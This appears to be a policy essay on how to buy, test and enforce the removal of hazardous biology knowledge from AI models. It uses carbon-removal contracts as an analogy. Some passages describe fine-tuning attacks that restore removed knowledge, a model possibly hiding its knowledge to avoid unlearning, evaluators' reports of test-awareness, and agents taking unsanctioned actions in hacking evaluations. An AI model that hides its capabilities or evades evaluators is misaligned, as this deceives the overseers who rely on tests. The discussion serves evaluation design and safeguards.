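Whether such a short period is worth buying depends on the price. In the invented $10 million contract, the removal is worth $49 million to everyone else if it protects them for as long as people use the model. Suppose people use the model for five years and the harm is spread evenly over that time, so each year of protection is worth $9.8 million. If the protection lasts 18 months, the buyer gets $14.7 million of protection for its $10 million. If a substitute arrives after four months, the buyer gets about $3.3 million. The purchase breaks even only if no substitute appears for about a year.

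Attackers with little money may have to wait longer than these lags suggest, because the best open-weight models need expensive hardware. The delay is still limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

### Hosted models

An update could bring the knowledge back into a hosted model, so the seller should answer for the removal in every version it offers, for as long as it offers the model. This is reasonable even if the obligation lasts for years, because the seller controls the weights throughout.

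The formula for T matters here mainly if somebody steals the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning access to customers. Somebody could still steal the weights after the developer retires the model, so the seller's duty should last until the developer deletes them. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the terms for open-weight models should apply from that day.

For a hosted model, the substitute limit affects the price more than it affects how long the seller's duty lasts. Based on the lags measured in 2026, a comparable open-weight model would arrive three to seven months after a leading hosted one. The buyer could pay for each period of protection separately and stop paying when a substitute appears. The developer might well keep the removal in place after that, since it would already have borne most of the cost.

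### Months instead of centuries

These horizons are far shorter than California's 100 years of forest monitoring, or even the 20 to 40 years typical of private carbon programmes, because a rival's release can make a cleaned model worthless, whereas other companies' emissions do not change the value of a stored ton. A seller that promised 100 years would in effect be insuring the buyer against every other AI developer's decisions.

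A short horizon is also easier to enforce, because a large AI developer will probably still exist in 18 months, while few forest owners will still own their land in a century.

The buyer's purchase is most like temporary carbon storage, which delays harm without ruling it out. Delay may be worth more here than it is for carbon, because defenders can use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparably capable open-weight model appeared five months later. Any flaw they fixed in that time stayed fixed. Preparing for a biological attack usually takes longer, since it may require new vaccines or better disease surveillance, so a delay of a few months would achieve less.

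## When to test again, and who should do it

A seller may be responsible for a removal for months or years, but the test at delivery shows only the model's condition on that day. Some later tests should follow a schedule, and others should follow events that could bring the knowledge back or make it easier to restore.

### Events that call for a test

After its first year of testing, AISI suggested in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators test a model again after significant changes, such as a major update or the opening of a fine-tuning service, and after outside discoveries, such as a new way around safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, has similar triggers for a new risk assessment. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before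 releasing the change.

An unlearning contract could use these triggers:

| Event | Who reports it | First test |
|---|---|---|
| The seller prepares a new version of a hosted model | The seller, before release | Unpublished questions, before and after a short round of fine-tuning |
| A compressed version appears | The seller if it offers that version, otherwise the tester | The same questions at the new precision, without fine-tuning |
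| The seller plans a fine-tuning service | The seller, before it opens | Fine-tuning through the service, on harmless and hazardous data |
| Researchers publish a better way to restore knowledge | Anyone | The new method, applied to the delivered file |

Hobbyists will almost certainly compress an open-weight model, so the tester should try the usual 8-bit and 4-bit versions before delivery and test again only when a new compression format becomes popular.

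*QUAIL* (2026), a paper on unlearning that survives compression, traces the failure to rounding, as Zhang and colleagues do. This suggests a quick first check for a tester who has the original and unlearned files, which is to compress both and count how many weights match. If nearly all do, the compressed model is practically the original and the removal has failed, so the tester doesn't need to ask it any questions. A low count does not prove that the removal worked, so the tester still has to ask the questions in that case.

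For a fine-tuning service, the harmless data should include sentences similar in structure to the unlearned questions but about other subjects, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that such text is especially effective at restoring the unlearned answers.

The seller might not report every change to a hosted model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes an early tool called stampr-AI that checks from the outside whether a hosted model has changed. A detected change could trigger a test even if the seller hadn't announced it.

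Testing every change in depth would take too long. AISI's pilot approach starts with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. More demanding tests, and eventually several weeks of expert work, follow only if the earlier results are worrying. AISI says it is still unclear how well the quick tests predict the slow ones. For unlearning, the quick test should include a little fine-tuning. In most of the methods Che and colleagues compared, a single training step exposed failures that questions alone had missed.

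### How often to test on a schedule

An update can bring back unlearned knowledge without the seller noticing, so some failures will not set off any trigger. The buyer needs scheduled tests to find these failures, and has to balance the cost of testing against the harm from failures that go unnoticed between tests.

Let c be the cost of a test and τ the time between tests, in years. The buyer then spends c ÷ τ a year on testing. Let λ be the average number of failures a year, where a failure means that the model no longer meets the promised standard, and let L be the loss for each year that a failure goes undetected. If failures are equally likely at any time, the average failure happens halfway between two tests and goes unnoticed for τ ÷ 2. The total yearly cost is

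K(τ) = c ÷ τ + λLτ ÷ 2

Testing less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c ÷ τ² + λL ÷ 2 = 0, which gives τ = √(2c ÷ (λL))

In an invented example, a test costs $50,000, the removal fails on average once every two years (λ = 0.5), and an undetected failure causes $4 million of harm a year. The best interval between tests is √(100,000 ÷ 2,000,000) = 0.224 years, or about 82 days. At that interval, the buyer spends about $224,000 a year on tests and expects the same amount of harm from undetected failures. The total is about $447,000 a year.

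The formula is accurate only when λτ, the expected number of failures between two tests, is small. When λτ is larger, the first failure in an interval tends to come early, and later failures add no undetected time because the model has already failed. In the example, λτ is 0.11 and the formula overstates the undetected time by about 4%. If λτ were 1, the formula would overstate it by 36%.

Nobody has measured λ for unlearning, but a rough guess is good enough. If the buyer's guess is a quarter of the true value, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, which raises the total cost by only 25%. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, a paper on the general problem, derives a schedule that limits the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown.

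Triggered tests reduce the need for scheduled ones, because λ should then include only the failures that no trigger would catch. If triggers caught three quarters of the failures in the example, λ would fall to 0.125 and the interval would double to 163 days.

The formula also assumes that a test never misses a failure. If each test finds a failure with probability q, independently of the other tests, the average undetected time rises from τ ÷ 2 to τ × (1 ÷ q − 1 ÷ 2). At q = 50% the average triples, and the best interval in the example shrinks to 47 days. A test that catches every failure is therefore worth up to three times the price of one that catches half. It may be worth even more in practice, because repeated tests are rarely independent, and a tester who uses the same weak attack every time will probably keep missing the same failure.

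A seller that knows the test dates for a hosted model could also prepare for them, for example by postponing a doubtful update. The tester can prevent this by testing on a random day within each 82-day period, which raises the average delay before detection from 41 days to only 48.

### What finding a failure can achieve

After detection, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, restore an earlier version or repeat the unlearning. Doing so ends most of the harm, and L can include nearly all of it.

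With an open-weight model, nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so L should include only the loss that an early result could prevent. A warning might, for instance, help health authorities prepare or stop another developer from relying on the same unlearning method. If warnings would prevent 5% of the $4 million yearly harm in the example, L is $200,000 and the formula gives an interval of one year. Since λτ is now 0.5, the formula overstates the benefit of testing, and the best interval is longer than that. The durability horizon for a leading open-weight model is probably only several months, so preventing harm does not justify any scheduled tests within it.

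The buyer of an open-weight model still has reason to test at delivery, after a published advance in reversing unlearning, and once before the last payment to the seller is due. The seller would lose money by failing the last test, so it has a reason to choose a more durable method at the start. The test result also helps the buyer decide whether to pay for that method again.

An open-weight model's file does not change after delivery, so later tests are useful mainly if they include methods developed since then.

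### What a passed test proves

Suppose a tester runs an attack n times with different random seeds and it never succeeds. If each run had a probability p of success, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If an attack fails in all n attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it when a side effect does not appear in any trial participant.

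After 60 failed runs, the success rate could still be as high as 5%. An attacker who can make ten attempts would then have up to a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the tester would need nearly 600 failed runs. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a fairly small model costs an estimated $200 per run, so the full test would cost about $120,000.

The runs must also be independent. If a tester fine-tunes one copy of the model and asks it 500 questions, that counts as one trial of the attack, because the same round of training affects all 500 answers.

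The rule does not cover attacks the tester did not sample, and real attackers do not choose at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations of fine-tuning settings and only one restores the knowledge. A tester who tries 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing it, and could then correctly report that fewer than 3% of the combinations work. But once somebody publishes the right combination, attackers will use it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises that when a drug study reports no harmful effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

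A larger budget can also change the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. By the same reasoning, a passed unlearning test gives a lower bound on the effort needed to restore the knowledge, but only for the methods the tester tried.

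A capable model might also hide its knowledge. OpenAI describes a test of its model GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception. The test gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead developers to make it unlearn something or to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 52% of the samples and in none of the control samples. A tester of unlearning should also look for such signs, since the seller is paid for low scores. Fine-tuning probably makes hiding knowledge harder because it trains the model directly to give correct answers.

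### A fixed budget and better methods

The contract should fix the attack budget and let the tester spend it on any method known on the day of the test. For the hypothetical $10 million contract, the budget might be 10²¹ operations, 1,000 published papers and 300 hours of specialists' time. The computing would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

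The questions' difficulty and the pass mark must not change. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies that includes AISI), makes a similar distinction. It says evaluators should always score a model's answers in the same way, but can vary how they draw out those answers if the aim is to find out what the model can do. It also says they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

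Later tests should use the best attack methods available at the time, because attackers will do the same, and a promise limited to the methods of 2026 could lose its value with the next published paper. The Commission's code likewise expects evaluators to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A removal could therefore pass at delivery and fail a year later although the file is the same. A seller may object that this changes the standard, but the seller promised that the removal would withstand a certain amount of computing, data and work, and that amount has not changed. A seller that wants to be judged only by the methods known at delivery can offer that, but the buyer should pay less for it.

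The complaint is more reasonable when a new method teaches virology so effectively that it would work just as well on a model that had never seen the hazardous data. So the tester should also run each new method on the reference model or its substitute, so that such a success does not count as a shortfall at delivery. OpenAI also warns that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate a risk, which is a good reason to set the budget before delivery and never raise it.

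Specialists' time is the hardest part of the budget to hold constant. With a good AI agent, a specialist may do in one hour in 2027 what took ten in 2026. The contract could let specialists use such agents, since attackers will have them, and count the agents' computing towards the 10²¹ operations.

When a tester adopts a new method, it should also repeat the old one. METR did something similar with its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and changed the software that ran them, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new setup. For a hosted model, using both methods shows whether a failure comes from the new version of the model or the new attack. Since small details of a test can reverse the verdict, a second laboratory should repeat any failed test before any payment.

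### Who should test, and who should pay

Britain's AI testing system was still voluntary in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". A purchase contract can go further by making the tests a condition of payment.

Qualified testers are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialist organisations in this field employ only a few hundred people who focus on the most advanced AI, and few of those are likely to be virologists. Testers also have no settled standard to follow. The International Network's guidance leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, although AISI has published principles and a list of questions for such tests. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for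 outside evaluators to certify a system as safe, but a certificate that only states which attack budget a removal withstood makes a much smaller claim.

A common worry about auditors is that the company they examine chooses and pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this can lead to automatic approval, as it did in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. One safeguard is to never let the fee depend on the result. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that tests AI models for biological risks, follows this rule. It asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no funding in other cases, and discloses the arrangement in its public reports. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access to future models.

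If the buyer pays the tester, the tester has a reason to find failures, because the buyer may recover money if the removal fails. It would be safer for both parties to put the fees for all planned tests into a separate account before delivery. A third party could then draw the tester by lot from a list both parties had approved, and neither could dismiss the tester afterwards. With tests every 82 days, a year of testing would cost about 2% of the hypothetical $10 million price.

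If many such contracts existed, a common fund could pay the testers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pool money for independent assessments, with the first contribution coming from the Frontier Model Forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* also considers payment by regulators or insurers. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but says there is too little evidence to recommend any one arrangement.

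### Access to the weights

Even for an open-weight model, the tester needs some things from the seller, including the original model for comparison and details of the data the seller removed.

A tester who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot run the most informative attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that stronger assurance will probably require access to the weights or permission to fine-tune the model. The seller will worry about theft, and the tester will worry that the seller might watch the test and prepare the model for the next one. Software can partly address both concerns. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, which runs an evaluation in a protected area of a chip to keep each side's material secret, but so far only on small models outside commercial use.

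Until this works for large models, testers can work at the seller's premises on equipment that the seller cannot monitor. The Commission's code lists access on the developer's premises as one option. It forbids developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and describes 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If a seller refuses the agreed access without a good reason, the contract should treat the test as failed.

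### Handling hazardous test material

The questions and the papers used for fine-tuning could help an attacker. A successful test also produces a working model with the knowledge restored, which is more dangerous. The tester should run the attack on computers with no internet connection and destroy the restored copy once a second laboratory has confirmed the result. Keeping the computers offline also limits what any AI agents the tester uses can do. eWeek reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs during AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, and that some of them reached real systems.

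SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it never shares, and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks other people have seen. It gives developers only overall scores, so that they cannot train a model to fail or pass particular questions. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests and searches public sources for them to find leaks. An unlearning tester needs the same precautions, because a seller that knew the 500 questions could suppress the answers to them and leave the rest of the subject in the weights.

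Secrecy makes results harder to check. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data sets on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, but it says whether the omission affects its conclusions and does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

Deciding whether to publish a recipe for restoring an open-weight model is harder. The Commission's code normally lets a developer delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days, which gives the developer time to fix the problem. Open weights can't be fixed this way, so the recipe would be just as dangerous after the delay. The tester should publish the verdict and the budget, and give the recipe only to the second laboratory and the relevant authorities.

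### Certificates that lapse

If a certificate has no end date, people may keep relying on an old test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that certificates expire after a limited time or lose their status automatically when something material changes. Each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. Like an expiring carbon credit, such a certificate must be replaced if anyone is to keep relying on it.

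For a hosted model, the certificate could last until the next scheduled test and cover only the weights whose fingerprint it records. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that experts have not agreed on how large a change should require a new certificate. An unlearning contract can avoid setting a threshold by suspending the certificate whenever the fingerprint changes. Passing a quick test that includes fine-tuning could then reinstate it until the next full test.

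An open-weight file keeps the same fingerprint, so its certificate needs a different condition. The Commission's code asks developers to update their risk reports on their most capable models every six months, but lets them skip the update if the model's abilities and the ways people can use it have not changed. That exception would be a mistake for unlearning, because better attacks can defeat a removal even if the file stays the same. The certificate should give the cutoff date for the published attacks the tester considered, and lapse if a credible new attack appears and nobody tests the file against it within, say, 60 days.

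A lapsed certificate shows only that nobody has confirmed the removal recently. The seller should not be able to use it to claim further payment, but the buyer should still need a failed test or a refusal of access to recover money already paid.

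## Holdbacks, clawbacks and shared reserves

Testing the model does little to protect the buyer if the seller keeps the money after a failure. The contract can include a holdback, which is part of the price that the buyer keeps until the model passes later tests, or a clawback, which is a right to recover money already paid. Either gives the seller a reason to work carefully and the buyer some compensation if the work fails. A private purchase contract and a tax rule, both for stored carbon, show how such terms work in practice.

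### Frontier's purchase terms

An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a producer's future output. Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) sets out standard terms for carbon removal. When Frontier first published the template in 2024, it said it had refined the terms over more than $300 million of purchases.

The buyer pays for each ton after delivery, once a verifier has checked it and a registry has recorded it. A ton counts only if it will stay in storage for at least 1,000 years. The agreement ends with the last delivery. The refund clauses outlast it, but no part of the price depends on a later check, so the buyer pays based on a forecast that the ton will stay in storage.

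What the supplier owes depends on what goes wrong:

- If the project produces fewer tons than planned, the buyer pays for fewer. It can end the contract if deliveries fall below an agreed minimum, but the supplier owes no damages.
- If delivered tons turn out to be invalid, the supplier must offer replacements that the buyer accepts, or refund the price.
- If stored carbon escapes because the supplier broke the agreement, including its rules on measurement and monitoring, the supplier again owes replacements or a refund.

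The template has no refund clause for a leak that occurs even though the supplier did everything right. It leaves such leaks to each project's technical protocol, which must include a plan for reversals "if appropriate". Other contracts go further. One template reviewed by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, requires the seller to maintain a pool of credits against reversals for as long as the storage is supposed to last. Another has a contractor monitor for reversals during that period and gives the buyer different remedies for avoidable and unavoidable ones.

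Payment on delivery protects a carbon buyer fairly well because deliveries are spread over years. According to Latitude Media, Frontier's buyers agreed to pay Lithos Carbon $57.1 million for 154,240 tons between 2024 and 2028, or about $370 a ton. A buyer who discovers a problem in the second year of such a deal still has much of the money. The main reason for a holdback in an unlearning contract is that an AI developer delivers a cleaned open-weight model only once, so a buyer who paid on delivery would pay the whole price before any of the later tests.

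### Taking back a tax credit

Section 45Q of the US tax code gives companies a tax credit for each ton of carbon dioxide they capture and store underground. If the carbon leaks, the government takes the credit back, which is called recapture. The IRS explained the rules when it issued the final regulations.

A company subtracts the year's leaks from the amount of carbon it stored that year. If the leaks are larger, it repays earlier credits for the difference, starting with the most recent year. For example, if it stores 100,000 tons and 130,000 tons leak from the same site that year, it gets no credit for that year and repays the credits on 30,000 tons from the year before. The rule starts with recent years partly because this order is simple and partly because newly injected carbon is the most likely to escape.

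Recapture doesn't depend on fault. A company may have to repay even if it held the strictest type of storage permit and met all its requirements. The exceptions are leaks unrelated to how the company chose, ran or maintained the site, such as those caused by a volcanic eruption or a terrorist attack.

The company's liability ends three years after it last claims the credit, or when monitoring stops if that is earlier. The IRS had proposed five years, and one commenter asked for 99. The IRS chose three because the risk of a leak falls as the carbon settles. But restoring unlearned knowledge gets cheaper every year, so only the early arrival of substitutes justifies a short liability period for unlearning.

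The IRS also refused to let companies avoid recapture by storing extra carbon to make up for a leak. An unlearning contract should apply a looser rule to hosted models, because their developer can withdraw a faulty version, but the strict rule suits open-weight models.

### How much money has to be at risk

Suppose the seller can choose between a cheap method and a robust one that costs k more. The cheap method fails with probability p₁ and the robust one with probability p₂. Tests detect a failure with probability d, and the seller then loses an amount B. On average, the cheap method costs the seller d·p₁·B in lost money, while the robust one costs k + d·p₂·B. The seller prefers the robust method if

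k + d·p₂·B ≤ d·p₁·B, which gives B ≥ k ÷ (d(p₁ − p₂))

In an invented example, robust work costs $2 million more than cheap work and lowers the chance of failure from 60% to 20%, and tests detect 80% of failures. The amount at risk, B, must then be at least 2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.4) = $6.25 million of the $10 million price. If less is at risk, a seller who cares only about money will choose the cheap work.

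Better tests reduce the amount the seller must put at risk. If the tests caught every failure, $5 million would be enough. If they caught only 40%, the seller would have to risk $12.5 million. That is more than the whole price, so no holdback could be large enough.

False alarms hurt the buyer too. If a test wrongly fails a good removal with probability f, the seller has less to gain from doing good work, and d in the formula becomes d − f. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises B from $6.25 million to $7.14 million and a careful seller's chance of losing the money from 16% to 24%. Both the buyer and the seller therefore benefit from having a second laboratory confirm every failure.

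Holding money back is expensive for a seller who has to borrow in the meantime. At an interest rate of 15%, going without $6.25 million for 18 months costs

6.25 × (1.15^1.5 − 1) = $1.46 million

If the money is held in an account that pays the seller 4% interest, the net cost falls to about $1.08 million. A large developer that can borrow at 6% would pay only $0.57 million before any interest.

Delay also makes the holdback a weaker deterrent. The seller pays for robust work now but would lose the holdback only in 18 months, and a seller who borrows at 15% values that $6.25 million at about $5.1 million today. The amount at risk has to rise to about $7.7 million to offset this. Finding failures sooner would help, which is another reason to run the hardest tests at delivery.

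### When the seller cannot pay

A clawback is worth only what the seller can pay when the buyer makes the claim. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a limited ability to pay weakens the incentive to be careful, even if the seller never goes bankrupt. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose.

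In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes a loss ℓ. Society is best off if the party minimises x + p(x)·ℓ. A risk-neutral party with assets y smaller than ℓ instead minimises x + p(x)·y, so it spends too little on care, and may spend nothing if y is small enough.

Suppose the buyer in the invented example pays the full $10 million at delivery and relies on a clawback, but the seller would have only $4 million left to repay. Robust work saves the seller 0.8 × 0.4 × $4 million = $1.28 million in expected repayments, less than the $2 million it costs. If A is the amount the buyer could realistically recover, the holdback has to be at least B − A, which here is $6.25 million − $4 million = $2.25 million. The buyer may need no holdback with a large developer, but needs the full $6.25 million with a start-up that has no other assets.

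The buyer can also put the money, or the duty to pay it, in other hands:

| Arrangement | If the seller goes bankrupt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback: the buyer keeps part of the price | The buyer still has the money | The seller has to borrow, and has to trust the buyer to pay |
| Escrow: a neutral third party holds the money | The money is normally out of reach of the seller's other creditors | The seller still has to borrow |
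| Bond: a bank or insurer promises to pay, then seeks repayment from the seller | The issuer pays | A weak seller may have to deposit collateral |
| Insurance: an insurer pays in return for a premium | The insurer pays | The seller may become careless |
| Clawback alone | The buyer joins the other creditors | It fails when the buyer most needs it |

Escrow is usually better than a simple holdback because it protects both sides. In CDR.fyi's *Open Standard Carbon Removal Offtake Agreement (OSCAR)*, another carbon template, the buyer may withhold any payment it disputes in good faith. A developer that has already published its model has no leverage over a buyer who abuses this right, whereas a carbon supplier with more tons to deliver has some.

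Insurance is the least reliable choice. As Shavell explains, a seller with few assets has little reason to buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. The buyer can require insurance, which improves the seller's work if the insurer can observe the seller's care and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the insured seller has less to lose and may take less care. An insurer could at least demand relearning tests before covering a model, but it has no claims history from which to calculate a premium. Frontier's template excuses suppliers from buying insurance that is not available on reasonable terms, and a buyer of unlearning would probably have to do the same.

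Buyers could also deal only with sellers above a certain size. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such a rule can exclude parties who should take part. A small firm that specialises in unlearning might do better work than a large developer but have too few assets to qualify.

Companies can also limit their exposure by signing through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Shavell suggests extending liability to related parties that have assets and can control the subsidiary. Frontier's template includes a form for a parent company to guarantee its subsidiary's obligations. The template also lets the buyer end the agreement if the supplier becomes insolvent, but this would not help a buyer of unlearning who has already received the model and paid for it.

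A poorer seller can still have a strong incentive to take care if the contract rewards it directly. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where proper care removes all liability, than under strict liability, where it only makes liability less likely. Suppose the contract excuses any seller that used an agreed robust method. The seller then avoids the whole expected penalty of the cheap method by spending the extra $2 million, so B needs to be only 2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6) = $4.17 million. But the buyer then bears the loss when the robust method fails, and needs an auditor to confirm that the seller used it. The seller also has no reason to improve on the agreed method.

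### One discovery and twenty contracts

Buyers could ask all sellers to pay into a shared reserve instead of holding money back from each one, as carbon projects contribute credits to a buffer pool. If twenty sellers, each with a $10 million contract, contributed $2 million apiece, the $40 million reserve could refund four contracts in full. That contribution is 20% of the price, close to the share of credits that forest owners in California set aside.

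If each removal has a 10% chance of failing, two failures are expected. The reserve is too small only if five or more fail. When the failures are independent, the probability of this is

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] = 4.3%

where P(n) is the probability that exactly n of the twenty fail. That seems tolerable, but removals are unlikely to fail independently. If all twenty sellers used the same method, a single discovery could break all twenty removals at once. Each contract would still have a 10% chance of failing, but the reserve would now be too small 10% of the time, and sixteen buyers would get nothing. If they shared the money equally, each of the twenty would get back a fifth of the price.

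Using several methods helps. Suppose 20 contracts are divided equally among five methods, each with an independent 10% chance of failing.

| How failures are linked | Chance that the reserve is too small | Average number of contracts left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty are independent | 4.3% | 0.06 |
| Five methods, with four contracts each | 8.1% | 0.36 |
| One method for all twenty | 10% | 1.6 |

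The reserve runs out only about twice as often in the last case as in the first, but the average uncovered loss is 28 times as large, so looking only at how often it runs out would miss most of the risk.

The middle row may be too optimistic, because tampering tests by Che and colleagues showed that one kind of attack can defeat several unlearning methods. Drought and a warming climate can also link forest fires, but people don't learn from a fire in Oregon how to burn down a forest in Maine.

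A shared reserve also gives each seller too little reason to be careful. If a seller's only loss from failure were its own $2 million contribution, robust work would save it 0.8 × 0.4 × $2 million = $0.64 million and cost $2 million. The actual saving is even smaller, because other members' failures can use up the contribution anyway.

Separate holdbacks do not have this weakness, because each buyer has its own money however many removals fail. But they tie up far more capital. Twenty holdbacks of $6.25 million total $125 million and cost the sellers about $29 million in interest over 18 months, compared with about $9 million for the reserve. The reserve is cheaper because it is sized on the assumption that most removals will hold. A sensible compromise is to cover shortfalls at delivery with each seller's own money and use the reserve only for later reversals that are nobody's fault. A large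 buyer such as a government could also accept the risk of many removals failing together and pay less for methods that many other sellers use.

### An invented term sheet

The following terms apply these calculations to the hypothetical $10 million purchase of a cleaned open-weight model. All the figures are illustrations.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Promise | The delivered file withstands the agreed attack budget. The seller answers for this for 18 months, or until an agreed tester finds an open-weight model that matches the original, uncleaned one on the hazardous biology test |
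| Payment | $3.75 million once the model passes the delivery tests, and $6.25 million into escrow until it passes a final test |
| Shortfall at delivery | The seller repays all $10 million. The buyer can claim for up to three years |
| Later reversal | The seller loses a share of the $6.25 million equal to the share of the 18 months still left |
| Seller's own acts | The seller repays all $10 million if it leaks or publishes a copy that still has the knowledge |
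| Exclusions | Attacks above the agreed budget, and knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt |
| Disclosure | Before signing, the seller lists every unlearning test the model has failed. Afterwards it reports new failures and leaks within ten days |
| Security | The seller's parent company guarantees repayment |
| Disputes | A second laboratory decides the technical questions, and arbitrators decide the rest. The escrow stays closed until they finish |

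Under the declining scale, the seller would lose $4.17 million for a reversal after six months and $2.08 million after twelve, because by then the buyer has had part of the protection it paid for. The scale doesn't apply to a shortfall, where the buyer never had any protection, so the full $10 million is at risk. That is more than the $7.7 million needed to make robust work worthwhile for a seller who borrows at 15%. After the escrow closes, the buyer depends on the guarantee.

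Ordinary commercial exclusions could leave a buyer of unlearning without the protection against hostile attacks that it is paying for. Frontier's template excuses a party whose performance suffers from an unforeseeable event beyond its control, and the 45Q rules make an exception for terrorist attacks. The contract should therefore state that neither a hostile attempt to restore the knowledge nor the publication of a better method excuses the seller, as long as the attack stays within the agreed budget.

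Once a project is operating, Frontier's template caps the supplier's liability for breach at the total contract value, with exceptions including fraud and gross negligence. A similar cap suits unlearning contracts. Without one, the seller might be liable for the consequences of a biological attack, which hardly any company could pay for or insure against.

Under the template, the parties' representatives meet within seven days of a request to discuss a dispute. If they can't agree within 30 days of that meeting, either side can take the dispute to arbitration in New York before a panel of three. An unlearning dispute will usually depend on a technical question, such as whether the laboratory stayed within the attack budget. If a second laboratory answers it, the arbitrators can decide the case from that laboratory's report without seeing the hazardous questions or the restored model.

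### Objections to clawbacks

Sellers may refuse to sign contracts with strict terms. Frontier has had this worry in the carbon removal market. Latitude Media's *What to know about Frontier’s carbon removal offtake template* (2024) reports that the template requires no collateral from suppliers and is lenient about delays and missed volumes. Hannah Bebbington, Frontier's head of deployment, said that some technologies will inevitably fail and that Frontier does not want failure to bring "enormous penalties" that might deter entrepreneurs and investors. She expects terms to become stricter as the market grows.

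The concern is reasonable, as the invented figures show. If robust work costs $8 million in total, the seller makes $2 million on the contract before any repayments. A careful seller still fails 20% of the time, so it repays about $1 million on average, and the holdback costs another $1.46 million in interest. Not counting any lawsuits it avoids by removing the knowledge, the seller would lose almost half a million dollars, and the buyer would have to offer a higher price.

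A higher price can still be good value. Under the earlier assumptions, 18 months of protection is worth $14.7 million to everyone else. Raising the chance of success from 40% to 80% adds about $5.9 million in expected benefit, which exceeds the $3.46 million cost of the better work and the interest. But if an unprotected substitute arrives after four months, the added benefit is only about $1.3 million. In that case, the buyer should not pay for robust work and probably should not buy the removal at all.

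Frontier is also lenient mainly toward suppliers that deliver too little, and it pays them only for what they deliver. It still demands replacements or a refund for invalid tons, and a removal that never happened is much closer to an invalid ton than to a late one. Alongside its offtake agreements, Frontier (2024) invites applications for prepurchases, which are smaller deals for companies at an earlier stage. Lithos had one in 2022 and was paid before delivering anything. To attract new companies, a buyer of unlearning could similarly pay a small firm to develop a method, with no clawback, and save the strict terms for buying a finished model.

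A second objection is that clawbacks reward sellers for hiding failures. Suppose a seller discovers a shortfall that outsiders have an 80% chance of finding. If it has to repay $10 million either way, staying silent costs it $8 million on average and confessing costs $10 million. A discount for confession fixes this. If q is the chance of being caught, the seller does better to confess when

repayment after confessing ≤ q × repayment after being caught

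Here the seller should repay at most $8 million if it reports the failure itself. The discount does not weaken the seller's incentive to do good work, because it already expected to lose $8 million from a failure. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of finding the shortfall, the repayment after reporting it could be at most $5 million.

The declining scale also tempts sellers to conceal reversals, since a seller who keeps quiet about one for six months saves about $2.1 million. The repayment should therefore depend on the date the seller first knew of the reversal. Sellers could also avoid learning about failures by not looking for them, so the contract should require them to run an agreed set of attacks before delivery and give the tester all the results. Paying outside researchers who report a failure privately would further raise the chance of detection, provided the seller promises not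 to sue them for testing its model.

The last objection is that repayment doesn't undo the harm. Even a full refund may be far smaller than the damage. Shavell notes that safety regulation and criminal penalties can influence people whose assets are too small for liability to deter them. A clawback helps mainly before delivery, by making robust work the more profitable choice. If the buyer is a government, a refund may go into the general budget, so the contract could send the money directly to other protection, such as vaccine research.
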